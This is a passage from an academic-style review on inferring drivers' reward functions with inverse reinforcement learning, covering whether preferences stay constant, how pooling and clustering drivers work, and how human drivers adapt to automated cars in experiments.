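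In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, θ stays fixed, so the robot never has a reason to discount an old observation. This also makes the problem easier to solve, because the human's only private information is her initial observation of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the pair can act optimally using only the current state and the robot's current belief about θ. Repeated IRL makes the same assumption about a person's θ across tasks. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the requirement that the human be rational but keeps the reward parameters, so a modeller can change the response rule without changing the reward.

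Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use the evolving form instead. In their model, θ can change at every step, with probabilities that depend on the present state, the present θ and the machine's action. At the merge, the automated car's braking could be such an action. They mainly ask which of a person's successive reward functions a machine should serve, and they point out that including θ in the state doesn't answer this. A forecaster doesn't have to answer it and needs only the rule by which θ changes. But their θ covers everything that affects a person's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and these may change for different reasons.

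### The case for constancy from economics

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that economists should treat tastes as stable, like the Rocky Mountains. When behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices, incomes, skills or information before supposing that people want something different. Stigler and Becker objected that appealing to changes in taste brings "endless degrees of freedom" and so can explain anything.

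Stigler and Becker assume that people have stable preferences over something more basic than the goods they buy. In their account of music, people want appreciation, which they produce from time spent listening and skill gained from past listening. A practised listener needs less time to produce the same amount of appreciation, so she consumes more of it, although she values it no more than before.

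A driver may accept smaller gaps in traffic as she gains experience. If her reward function contains the gap in seconds, her weight on the gap has fallen. If it contains the chance of a collision given her skill, her weight on that chance may not have changed. Whether her weights are constant therefore depends partly on which features the modeller chose.

Habit has a similar explanation. Making a decision takes effort, so a person may sensibly repeat an old choice until it is worth reconsidering. Stigler and Becker illustrate this with a shopper who stays with one supplier between occasional searches for a better price. To adapt their calculation to the commuter, suppose that rethinking how she handles the merge costs her C, and that the cost of following an outdated habit grows by d every morning. If she rethinks every r mornings, then

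average cost per morning = C/r + d(r − 1)/2

which is lowest at r = √(2C/d). If C is 2 and d is 0.04, she rethinks every ten mornings. After a software update she could go on driving as before for more than a week, and then change abruptly, with the same reward function throughout.

Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis has no direct proof and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. They support it by reinterpreting addiction, habit, advertising and fashion, which shows that constant tastes are compatible with a great deal of changing behaviour, but not that tastes are constant. Their thesis takes the contextual form, since skill and information alter what a person does from one occasion to the next. Premise 3 doesn't need their further claim that different people have much the same tastes.

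Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, gave a different reason for wanting constant parameters. Economists were using statistical relationships in past data to forecast the effects of new policies. Those relationships reflected decisions people had made while expecting the old policies to continue, and people who understand a new policy decide differently.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that invest. The standard forecasts treated any credit as permanent, but a firm that expects the credit to end soon has a reason to invest earlier. Lucas considered a credit that lasts one year on average and then disappears for an average of five years. He calculated that introducing it would raise the capital firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the standard forecast, though he expected a more realistic treatment of delays to reduce this figure somewhat.

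How often the commuter passes is a statistical relationship of the same kind. She made her decisions expecting the automated car to drive as it always has, and a software update is equivalent to a new policy. Forecasting her behaviour after the update requires quantities that don't depend on the software, and her reward function is a natural candidate. But Lucas's argument shows only that the forecast needs such quantities, not that her reward function is one of them.

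The forecaster also has to know what the commuter will expect after the update. Lucas thought this was feasible when people understand the new policy, for instance because it follows an announced rule, but not when the policy is a series of unexplained decisions. By that standard, a manufacturer that updates its cars without telling anyone makes the commuter harder to predict.

Lucas accepted that forecasters could do well in the short run by letting parameters drift, which is the evolving form. He discussed a model by Cooley and Prescott in which the parameters take a random step each period. If the value the commuter places on a second changed each morning by a random step with a standard deviation of 0.1, tomorrow's forecast would be only slightly less accurate. After 100 mornings, the total change would have a standard deviation of 1, which is the difference between the patient driver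 and the hurried one.

### Preferences constructed at the moment of choice

These arguments assume that a person has preferences before she chooses. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences while choosing. In one study, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people in a Las Vegas casino two bets, each worth nine chips on average. The first gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. People chose the two bets about equally often, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one, they priced the second higher 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the first bet, 87% still put a higher price on the second.

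A study of road safety found a similar inconsistency. When people chose between two programmes, 67% preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. The weight people appear to put on safety can therefore depend heavily on how a researcher measures it.

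Weights may also shift while someone is deciding. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked 28 students to choose between two imaginary job offers. The students rated job features, such as salary and commuting time, before choosing, at the point of decision and a week later. By the point of decision, their ratings had moved to favour the offer they were choosing. A week later, the desirability ratings had returned to about their original level. In a second experiment, with 82 students, the shift disappeared within 15 minutes.

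Importance ratings, which are closer to the weights in a reward function, recovered less clearly. On a scale from 0 to 8, the importance of features that counted against the chosen job fell from 5.7 to 4.57 and was only 4.75 after a week. These were stated opinions about imaginary jobs, so they are weak evidence about driving. If drivers behave in the same way, a commuter who is inclined to pass will briefly care less about the risk, and an observer who sees her only at such moments will infer too low a weight on safety.

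Even if people construct their preferences in the moment, their reward need not change between episodes. If the commuter constructs the same preferences at the same ramp every morning, an observer will infer the same weights each time and can predict her next merge. Predicting how she will drive on another road is harder, because she may construct different preferences there or under different time pressure.

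Repetition also seems to help stabilise preferences. Slovic reports that two teams of economists eventually eliminated reversals like those in the casino with markets that had repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) studied students' preferences among unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and payment, a domain in which nobody had experience. The students' preferences stabilised fastest when they had to make real trade-offs, such as accepting a louder noise for more money.

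A commuter who merges every day makes similar trade-offs each time and sees the results immediately, so her preferences about merging are probably more settled than a gambler's. Her first few encounters with an automated car are more like the unfamiliar noises, so a forecaster might do better to give them less weight than later ones, which the identical form would not allow.

### Whether evidence could count against constancy

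A critic can object that no observation could refute the contextual form. Even if the commuter's weights change every day, adding the date to the state lets a single reward function fit her whole record, with separate values for each date. That function never changes, but it contains no information about tomorrow. Adding her mood has the same problem if the observer infers it from whether she passed. The objection also applies to Stigler and Becker, because unmeasured skill can provide as many degrees of freedom as unmeasured taste.

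Even if no test could refute the general claim that a reward is constant with respect to some unspecified features, a researcher can replace it with a refutable claim about specific features. To test that claim, the researcher chooses the features in advance, measures them without using the behaviour they are supposed to explain, fits the weights to some episodes and then predicts new ones.

For example, a researcher could measure lateness by the time the commuter left home. The contextual model predicts that she passes with probability 0.73 when late and 0.27 otherwise, while a rival model with w fixed at 1.5 predicts 0.50 every morning. Suppose she is late on ten of the next twenty mornings. If she passes on seven of the late mornings and three of the others, these observations are about five times as probable under the contextual model as under the rival. If she passes on five of each,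 they are about eleven times less probable under the contextual model than under the rival. Twenty mornings would not be conclusive, but they could clearly count against the contextual model.

A failed prediction would not show that her reward had changed, because the researcher might have left out the relevant feature. The researcher can legitimately add that feature afterwards, as long as the revised model is then tested on further mornings.

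### Changed rewards and changed response rules

If a driver's behaviour changes but her reward function does not, she may have new beliefs, a new skill or a new expectation of the other driver, or she may have dropped a habit. Rawat and Rust explain that holding the reward fixed can help an observer infer a person's beliefs. For example, tennis players serving in a match presumably want to win the game, so Anderson and colleagues (2025) could treat the reward as known and infer what the players believed about each direction of serve.

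A driver who is late for a flight passes where she would normally yield. Her reward may include a large penalty for missing the flight, which makes her seem to value time itself more. If the penalty is 100 and each second she saves lowers the chance of missing the flight by one percentage point, a second is worth 1 more than usual, which is enough to turn the patient driver into the hurried one. Alternatively, the rush may have made her agitated and less careful. One way to separate these explanations is to observe her next merge after she hears that the flight is delayed by two hours. If the deadline was responsible, she should go back to normal at once, whereas agitation would probably take a while to fade.

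Rain makes a driver more likely to yield, and constant weights predict this because rain raises the risk. In the merge example, a hurried driver facing a wet-road risk of 4 should pass half the time. If she passes only 27% of the time, she may believe that the risk is 5, or she may judge it correctly but weight it 1.25 times as heavily as in the dry. To distinguish these explanations, she could practise braking on a wet track until she knows how well the car stops. If she had overestimated the risk, she should then pass half the time, but if she cares more about safety in the rain, she should still pass 27% of the time.

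After a near miss, a driver may yield for weeks because she has become more averse to collisions, because she thinks one is more likely, or because she no longer trusts her own judgement of gaps. A simulator that displayed the true probability of a collision for each gap would remove most of the uncertainty behind the last two explanations. If she were still unusually cautious, she would probably be more averse to collisions. That aversion should also affect her driving elsewhere, such as how closely she follows a lorry, while a belief about one junction should mostly affect how she drives there.

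The speed of her recovery is a less reliable clue. Suppose she had had one close call in 1,000 merges. A second doubles her estimate of the risk, and if she gives all merges equal weight, she needs about 1,000 more without incident to bring it back down. At one merge per working day, that takes about four years, so a change of belief could explain caution that lasts for months. It is harder to explain caution that disappears in a week this way, unless she gives recent events much more weight than old ones.

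The last case is a driver who has learned that the automated car always brakes. Suppose passing gains her 2w and carries a risk of 5 if the other car presses on and 1 if it hangs back. At first w is 2, she expects the car to hang back one time in four, and she passes half the time. Later she passes 88% of the time. This could be because she now expects the car to hang back three times in four, or because w has risen to 3. The two explanations give the same forecast for the familiar car but different forecasts elsewhere.

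| The other car | Chance of passing if her expectation changed | Chance of passing if her weight changed |
|---|---|---|
| The familiar automated car | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| A human driver, who she still thinks will hang back one time in four | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| The automated car after an update that she knows makes it always press on | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Observing her merges with human drivers would therefore distinguish between the explanations before the manufacturer released the update. The comparison works only if she can tell the two kinds of car apart. If she can't, what she has learned from the automated car will also affect how she treats human drivers, and a change in her expectations will look like a change in a reward weight.

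## Rewards that differ by driver, trip and time

Researchers often fit one reward function to recordings of many drivers, as Ziebart and colleagues did with the Pittsburgh taxis. That function may not describe any of the drivers, even if each driver's weights stay constant.

### How pooling can describe nobody

Suppose half the drivers on a road prefer a headway (the time gap to the car ahead) of one second and the other half prefer three seconds. Each driver's actual headway varies around her preferred one with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. If the reward is −w(headway − preferred headway)², the formula from the commuter's acceleration example gives w = 1/(2 × 0.5²) = 2 for both groups.

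Fitting one reward to all the drivers gives a preferred headway of two seconds. The mean squared deviation is now 1.25, of which 1 comes from the difference between the groups, so w falls to 0.4. The pooled reward describes a driver who aims for two seconds but doesn't much mind missing it, and none of the drivers is like that. It predicts that 35% of headways will be between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds, but only 16% are.

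At the merge, an equal mix of patient drivers (w = 1) and hurried ones (w = 2) gives a pooled estimate of w = 1.5. On a dry morning, this estimate gives every driver a 0.50 probability of passing, but the correct probability is 0.27 for patient drivers and 0.73 for hurried ones. The group average is correct only while conditions stay the same. If the risk of passing rises from 3 to 5, the pooled estimate gives a forecast of 12% of drivers passing, but 16% actually pass.

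### Sorting drivers into types

The usual remedy is to assume a few types of driver, each with its own reward function, and to estimate the types and the rewards together. Take four commuters who passed on 2, 3, 7 and 8 of ten dry mornings. A simple method works as follows:

1. Choose a number of types and guess the weights for each.
2. Assign each driver to the type whose reward makes her record most probable.
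3. Refit each type's weights to the drivers assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.
5. Start again from other guesses and with other numbers of types, and keep the result with the best score.

This is a version of expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for data with hidden categories. The score has to penalise extra types, because more types always fit at least as well. Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, use the Bayesian information criterion:

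score = log-likelihood − (K/2) · log n

where K is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of records. For the four commuters, counting one passing rate per type and treating the types as equally common, it gives:

| Types | Passing rates | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.50 | −28.4 |
| Two | 0.25, 0.75 | −26.7 |
| Four | 0.20, 0.30, 0.70, 0.80 | −30.5 |

The best choice is two types, with w = 0.95 and w = 2.05. A fifth commuter who had passed on five mornings would fit both types equally well. The method above would have to assign her to one type, while the more common "soft" version would count half of her record towards each.

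Nikolaidis and colleagues studied people who shared a task with an industrial robot. They assumed that people follow only a few broad strategies, so they grouped them into types by their sequences of actions. They tried between two and ten types, running the grouping from twenty starting points for each number. They then used IRL to learn a reward for each type, representing what people wanted the robot to do. When a new person arrived, the robot computed a belief about her type from a few demonstrations.

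Grouping by actions can separate people who want the same thing. A hurried commuter passes 73% of the time in the dry and 50% in the rain, so two hurried commuters from towns with different weather may look like different types. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, group the demonstrations and learn the rewards simultaneously, without fixing the number of groups in advance. If the risk is one of the features, such a method can infer the same weights for both commuters.

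Once the types are known, forecasting for a new driver works as it did for the commuter who was either patient or hurried, except that the prior comes from the other drivers. If only a quarter of them are hurried, the predicted probability that the new driver passes starts at 0.38 and rises to 0.60 after she passes twice. With equal numbers of each type, it would rise to 0.68 after she passes twice.

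Estimating several rewards can be slow if every round requires new planning calculations. Some methods avoid this by starting from a copy of the driver's policy. If that policy is the best one for her reward, no small change to it can raise her total reward, so the weighted effects on the features must cancel out. Suppose a slightly longer headway would lower her progress total by 2 and raise her safety total by 1. Her weight on safety must then be twice her weight on progress. If the weights add up to one, they are 2/3 for safety and 1/3 for progress. The method needs an accurate copy of the policy, and the same condition would hold at the worst policy, where the slope of the total reward is also zero.

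Real drivers don't separate into types as neatly as the four commuters. Wen, Jian and He (2023), in *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, sorted most of their recordings of one human-driven car following another into a non-aggressive and an aggressive group. Headways averaged 2.69 seconds (standard deviation 0.81) in the non-aggressive group and 1.98 seconds (standard deviation 0.53) in the aggressive group. These figures and the group sizes imply that the difference between the groups accounts for only about 16% of the variance in headway, even though headway was one of the eight features used to form them. The rest is variation within the groups, some of it from lasting differences between drivers and some from whatever was happening in the few seconds recorded.

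### When the type changes

A driver may also behave like different types on different trips. One response is to sort trips instead of drivers, so that the same commuter can appear in both groups. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* allows several reward functions within a single trajectory. The method learns the rewards together with the probability of switching between them in each state, including states the person never visited. For example, a driver near her exit might switch from a reward for speed to one for reaching the slow lane. But a single reward function could describe the same behaviour if its features included the distance to her exit, so a switch may only mean that the model lacks a relevant feature.

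A researcher can look for a lasting change between episodes by fitting separate weights before and after each possible date in the finished record. Suppose the commuter passes on two of the first ten mornings and eight of the next ten. Splitting the record there raises the log-likelihood by 3.9. The criterion above subtracts a penalty of 3.0 for the extra weight and the choice of date, so it narrowly favours the split. With three passes and then seven, the gain is only 1.6 and the method keeps a single reward. A commuter who went from patient to hurried would be expected to produce about three passes and then seven, so the method can easily miss a real change of that size with only ten mornings on each side.

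### The same driver on different trips

Whether a driver's history is useful depends on how much of the variation in behaviour lies between drivers and how much lies within them. Let B be the variance between drivers' long-run average headways, and W the variance of one driver's headway from trip to trip. After n trips, the best forecast gives her own average a weight of

nB / (nB + W)

and gives the rest of the weight to the average of all drivers, assuming that both kinds of variation follow bell curves.

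If the standard deviation is 0.3 seconds between drivers and 0.4 seconds between trips by the same driver, a driver's own average gets a weight of 0.36 after one trip and 0.85 after ten. The typical forecast error is 0.5 seconds without her history and still 0.4 seconds with an unlimited history. Reducing it further requires information about today's trip, because her average doesn't show what kind of trip she is on.

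Estimating B and W requires at least two trips from each of several drivers. Huang and colleagues had only one trip per person on Highway 101, so the gain from personal rewards in their data can't separate the two.

Some of the variation within drivers comes from the type of road. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) reports a mean headway of 1.42 seconds on highways. It also reports extreme headways, a measure of the smallest gaps drivers leave, of 0.44 seconds on highways and 0.80 seconds on local roads. A headway preference fitted on one type of road may therefore be wrong for the other.

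How closely people follow also depends on the vehicle ahead. In the simulator study *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), people drove in traffic with different proportions of automated trucks. As the proportion rose, the share of following time spent less than one second behind the vehicle ahead fell from 13.9% to 7.7%. This happened because drivers were following trucks more often, not because they had become more cautious. In 179 drives where the same person followed both kinds of vehicle, drivers kept gaps under 1.5 seconds for 28.3% of their time behind cars and 13.2% of their time behind trucks. Neither figure changed significantly with the proportion of automated trucks.

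With those two percentages, a driver who spends 20% of her following time behind trucks has a short gap 25% of the time. If trucks make up 60%, the figure falls to 19%. A model that leaves out vehicle type would attribute the drop to a greater weight on safety, and would then mispredict her gaps on a day with few trucks.

Surrounding traffic can even reverse the effect of automated cars on headway. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026), in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, review a simulator experiment by Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi in which the automated cars looked like any others. On the main highway, average headway rose from 3 seconds in human traffic to 3.5 seconds among automated cars. Near on-ramps it fell from 2.3 to 1.3 seconds, so a single adjustment for automated traffic would have the wrong sign in one of the two places.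 The fall may have occurred because the right-hand lane was more congested near the ramps.

### Over several years

Travel-choice models, which predict decisions such as whether to commute by car or train, raise the question of constancy over longer periods. To test it, a researcher estimates the weights from one survey and uses them to predict choices in a survey taken years later. A common measure compares the old weights with weights fitted to the new survey:

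transfer index = [L(old weights) − L(shares only)] / [L(new weights) − L(shares only)]

where L is the log-likelihood of the later choices, and "shares only" means a model that knows just how popular each option is. If the three log-likelihoods are −560 for the old weights, −550 for the new weights and −650 for the shares, the index is 0.9, so the old weights keep 90% of the possible improvement.

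If the two surveys cover different people, a high index shows only that the population's weights have stayed much the same, as with the pooled taxi drivers, so it is weaker support for premise 3 than it may appear. To test whether a person's reward stays constant, the researcher has to interview the same people again.

A low index can also be misleading. Suppose the weight on a minute of travel falls from 0.05 to 0.04 and the weight on a pound from 0.20 to 0.16. A minute is still worth 25 pence to the traveller, so her trade-offs have not changed. But her choices have become noisier, which is a change in the response rule. If she used to choose an option 88% of the time, she now chooses it 83% of the time.

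### Automated and human partners

If drivers have different rewards around automated cars than around human-driven ones, a reward learned in ordinary traffic won't transfer to the commuter's merge with the automated car. Wen and colleagues inferred separate rewards for following each kind of car, using recordings made by Waymo's automated cars. In 264 of the recorded events a driver followed an automated car, and in 1,376 a driver followed a human-driven one. Each event lasted at least 15 seconds on a straight stretch of highway. They estimated Q with a neural network and calculated the reward from it. The method predicted drivers' spacing behind automated cars more accurately than four alternatives.

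Wen and colleagues conclude that drivers have different preferences when following automated cars than when following human-driven ones. For non-aggressive drivers travelling at 12 to 16 metres per second, the reward was highest 22 to 28 metres behind an automated car and 14 to 20 metres behind a human-driven one. Aggressive drivers also preferred more space behind automated cars at similar speeds.

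Wen and colleagues did not compare the same people in both conditions. They treated the events as independent and used an unpaired statistical test, so the drivers following automated cars may have been different people from those in the comparison group. The sorting into types makes this a serious problem.

| Group | Behind automated cars | Behind human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|
| Non-aggressive | 2.75 s | 2.69 s |
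| Aggressive | 2.24 s | 1.98 s |
| Both groups together | 2.46 s | 2.48 s |

Headways are longer behind automated cars in each group but slightly shorter when the groups are combined, because 56% of the drivers behind automated cars were classed as aggressive, compared with 29% of those behind human-driven cars. Wen and colleagues grouped drivers separately for each kind of lead car, so a driver classed as aggressive behind an automated car might not be behind a human-driven one. An earlier analysis of Waymo data by Wen, Cui and Jian, which Reddy and colleagues review, found shorter headways behind automated cars (2.23 seconds) than behind human-driven ones (2.38 seconds).

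The rewards also differ by more than the behaviour does. At 14 metres per second, the midpoints of the two preferred distances correspond to headways of 1.8 and 1.2 seconds, a difference of 0.6 seconds. The observed averages for non-aggressive drivers differ by only 0.06 seconds, though those averages cover all speeds. This may be partly because more than one reward can explain behaviour in one environment, so two rewards estimated separately can look different even when a single reward fits both sets of data. A better test would be to fit one shared reward to all the events, allowing for how each kind of leader moves, and check whether the predictions get worse.

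Automated lead cars do move differently from human-driven ones. Many studies find shorter headways behind automated cars, and *Beyond behavioural change* uses data from Lyft's automated cars to examine why. It tests three explanations that don't require drivers to treat automated cars differently: the two kinds of lead car were recorded in different traffic states, automated lead cars vary their driving less, and they have a different driving style. All three contributed to the shorter headways.

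### Preference or belief

Even if the same people did keep more space behind automated cars, their preferences might be the same as when they follow other cars. The state in Wen and colleagues' model includes only the follower's speed, the spacing and the relative speed, not what the follower expects the leader to do. If the follower fears that an automated car will brake without warning, the method can represent that fear only as a preference for more distance.

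Experiments can separate the two by changing what people believe about a car while keeping its behaviour the same. Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2024, *In the driver's mind*) put 30 people in a simulator behind a slow car on a two-lane road and had them repeatedly decide whether to overtake before an oncoming car arrived. In one session they knew the oncoming car was automated. In the other, the experimenter sat at a second simulator and pretended to drive it, but the same program controlled the car in both sessions.

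Mohammad and colleagues found no evidence that believing a human was driving affected whether people overtook. The belief multiplied the odds of overtaking by 1.13, with a 95% interval of about 0.89 to 1.43. For someone who otherwise overtakes half the time, that interval means overtaking between 47% and 59% of the time, so the study rules out a large average effect but not a modest one. By comparison, starting the oncoming car 280 metres away instead of 240 multiplied the odds by about seven.

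An average close to zero can result from opposite reactions that cancel out, and Mohammad and colleagues did observe substantial differences between individuals. In a field experiment by Zhao and colleagues, described by Reddy and colleagues, drivers who could recognise an automated car followed it more closely if they believed in the technology and stayed further back if they were sceptical. The difference disappeared when they couldn't recognise the car. A pooled reward for following automated cars would average the believers and the sceptics, just as pooling averaged the drivers who preferred one and three seconds.

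Drivers' behaviour may also depend on what they have heard about automated cars. Mohammad and colleagues note that in two earlier studies, drivers accepted smaller gaps with automated cars after being told how such cars behave. Studies that gave no such information found no difference. This suggests that expectations explain the difference, since learning how a car drives gives people little reason to value their time or safety differently.

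In their own simulator experiment, Reddy and colleagues varied the leader's appearance and driving style separately, so some cars looked automated but drove like a human, and others looked human-driven but drove like an automated car. Drivers kept shorter headways behind automated cars, the opposite of the preference Wen and colleagues inferred. Separating the two factors is useful because an effect of appearance alone must come from the driver's expectations or attitudes, whereas an effect of driving style could arise even if she didn't know what kind of car she was following.

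Observations of cut-ins are harder to interpret. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo cars with 3,172 in front of human-driven cars nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres for the Waymo cars and 9.57 metres for the others. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may deliberately cut in closer because a Waymo car won't contest the gap, or may have come to see less risk because it brakes reliably. Both explanations concern what drivers expect the car to do, so neither requires a change in the drivers' reward weights.

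Speed may also be a simpler explanation for the shorter gaps in front of Waymo cars, because a faster car pulls away after cutting in and can accept a shorter gap at the same risk. Drivers who cut in front of a Waymo car were typically 6.9 km/h faster than it, compared with 3.8 km/h for cut-ins in front of human drivers. Alhuraish and colleagues treat the larger speed difference as a sign of exploitation, but time to collision was undefined for 91% of the Waymo cut-ins because the cars were not closing on each other. The difference in gaps remained when they compared target cars travelling at similar speeds, but they didn't match the cut-ins on how much faster the other driver was going. Gaps under five metres were less common in front of the Waymo cars, at 9.1% against 14.4%.

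"Automated" may also be too broad a category. In *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024) found that human drivers took advantage of Lyft cars more often than Waymo cars, and suggest this is because Lyft's cars drove more conservatively. They compared timing when the human went first with timing when the automated car did, and found a statistically significant difference only for Lyft. The contrast between the companies is weaker than the significance results suggest. The largest distance between the two cumulative distributions at crossings was 0.18 for Lyft and 0.13 for Waymo, so the Waymo result may be non-significant partly because there were fewer Waymo encounters. The two companies also recorded their data in different cities.

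### Rewards that depend on context

If the differences follow from measurable circumstances, the modeller can include them in the reward. A simple version gives each circumstance its own adjustment to the weights:

w = w₀ + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₘuₘ

Here w₀ contains the driver's ordinary weights, each c measures a circumstance (for example, 1 if it is raining and 0 if not), and each u is the change in her weights associated with that circumstance. The constancy assumption now applies to w₀ and each u, which is the contextual form of premise 3.

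Predicting a driver's behaviour separately for each set of conditions requires much more data. Suppose the commuter may be late or on time, the road wet or dry, and the other car automated or human-driven, which makes eight combinations. Estimating how often she passes to within ten percentage points takes about 100 mornings for each combination, or 800 in all. At one merge every working day, that is more than three years, and her preferences could change in that time.

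The rare combinations would take far longer. If she is late one day in ten, the road is wet one day in five and the other car is automated one day in ten, all three coincide about once in 500 mornings, if these are independent. The formula above avoids this problem by adding the adjustments, so it needs four numbers per feature instead of eight and can predict her driving under a combination that has never occurred. But it assumes that being late changes her weights by the same amount in the rain as in the dry, and few records would be long enough to check this.

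Data from other drivers can partly make up for what is missing. Multi-task methods estimate the rewards of many people or situations together, and write each one as shared weights plus an individual difference. A penalty keeps the differences small unless the data support larger ones. As with the weighted average of headways, a driver with two recorded merges gets a forecast based mostly on the shared weights, while a driver with two hundred gets one based mostly on her own driving. If drivers fall into distinct types, though, the shared weights may not fit any of them well, and it is better to pull each driver's estimate towards the average for her type.

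How well a contextual reward transfers depends on which variables the modeller chooses. A variable that records only whether the other car is automated would have the same value for Lyft and Waymo cars, and would provide no useful information about a new model of car. Measurements of how hard a car usually brakes and how often it gives way would apply to any car, including a human-driven one, but would not capture what a driver believes about a car she has never encountered.

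## Drivers who adapt to the automated car

The commuter remembers earlier mornings, so what the automated car does at one merge can change how she responds at the next. Premise 4 of the argument for prediction, that her response rule stays the same, could then fail. Experiments can test this by having the same people meet the same automated car many times.

### Thirty-six encounters with the same car

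*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which people repeatedly encountered an automated car in simulated traffic. Sagheb and colleagues used it as the starting point for their 2025 model of adapting drivers. Participants met the car twelve times in each of three settings: a highway, a junction and a roundabout. Forty-five people took part online, where they watched an animation of the start of each encounter and then chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. Ten others drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals.

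The car used the best-response model, so it treated every encounter as a separate game in which it moved first and the human made the best reply. At each moment its reward was

car's reward = −(human's speed) − 10 if the cars collide

so it did best by slowing the person down without a crash. It assumed that the person's reward was the score on her screen, which went up with her speed and down if she left the road or, much more heavily, if she crashed.

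Online, people passed more often in their last encounter than in their first. The published test statistics are enough to work out how many people switched. Because each choice was either to yield or to pass, the statistic is the number who switched to passing minus the number who switched to yielding, divided by the square root of the total number who switched, and only one pair of counts fits each setting.

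| Setting | Yielded first, passed last | Passed first, yielded last | Same choice both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 21 | 0 | 24 |
| Junction | 20 | 2 | 23 |
| Roundabout | 8 | 4 | 33 |

The totals also reproduce the statistic for all three settings together (43/√55 = 5.80). At the roundabout the change was not significant (p = 0.25). People rarely yielded there even at the beginning, which left little room for yielding to decrease. Sagheb and colleagues suggest this may be because people thought they had right of way.

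The study measured how far the ten people who drove in person got along the road. They got further in the last encounter than in the first in all three settings. The average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains was about 0.8 on the highway, 1.0 at the junction and 1.8 at the roundabout. The change was therefore clearest at the roundabout, where the online choices had shown none. A driver who always goes first can still learn to do it faster, but a choice between two options doesn't show this.

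Participants might simply have been getting better at the simulator. To prevent this, Sagheb and colleagues had them practise without any automated cars until they consistently reached expert-level scores. Most of the improvement in steering probably happened during this practice, and the online participants didn't steer. But participants couldn't learn how to get round another car by practising on an empty road. The experiment also had no comparison group that met a human-driven car equally often, so some of the change may come from growing familiarity with simulated traffic in general.

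### A fixed score and changing behaviour

The scoring rules were the same in the twelfth encounter as in the first, but participants' behaviour changed. If the score was what they wanted, behaviour can change even when the reward function stays constant.

The best-response model assumes that the driver already knows the car's plan when she responds, so she has nothing to learn. A real driver has to guess the plan and can get better at it. With the payoffs used earlier for a car that may press on or hang back, passing is worth 4q − 1 more to the commuter than yielding, where q is her estimate of the probability that the car hangs back. She starts as though she had seen the car hang back on one morning in four, and after that it hangs back every time she passes.

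| Times she has passed | Her estimate of q | Chance that she passes next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The driver's reward function is the same in every row, and she learns how the automated car responds only on the mornings when she passes. A driver who always yields never finds out whether the car would have braked for her, so a cautious driver may yield for weeks and then change quickly after one or two successes. An observer who had seen only her long, steady record of yielding would have been too confident that she would continue.

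The counts in the table could also be explained by a change in the participants' rewards. Sagheb and colleagues fixed the score but could not control what participants cared about. Someone whom the same car has blocked ten times may want to get past it regardless of the score. Her reward would then have changed, and premise 3 would have failed instead of premise 4.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by including occasional encounters where passing is visibly a bad idea, for instance because the car is already too close to stop. A participant who has only learned what the car usually does should then yield as often as she would have at the start, whereas one who has come to hate being blocked should sometimes pass anyway and lose the points.

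### A one-lane bridge with money at stake

An earlier experiment controlled the participants' incentives better by paying them. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, built an online game in which a person and an automated car approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The closer car has right of way. Each of the 20 rounds paid 13 cents, minus one cent for every two seconds the person took to get across.

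For 18 participants, the automated car was always cautious and backed off if the participant drove onto the bridge out of turn. For the other 37, the car retaliated in the round after such an incident by creeping across the bridge. This held the participant up for about 18 seconds, so the round paid no more than two cents. If the participant then respected the car's right of way, the car went back to driving normally.

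About 15% of each group never forced the car back. Of those who did, all 16 in the group with the cautious car did it again, compared with 17 of 31 in the group with the retaliating car. The payment rule stayed the same throughout, but participants' comments suggest that their knowledge of the car changed. One described it as "completely submissive". Only 32% of the group with the cautious car rated their own driving as fair, so most had not convinced themselves that they had a right to the bridge.

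This is better evidence than the displayed score that behaviour can change while the reward stays the same, but people cared about more than the payment. Some of those who never forced the car back may have thought that doing so was wrong, although others may not have discovered that it would work.

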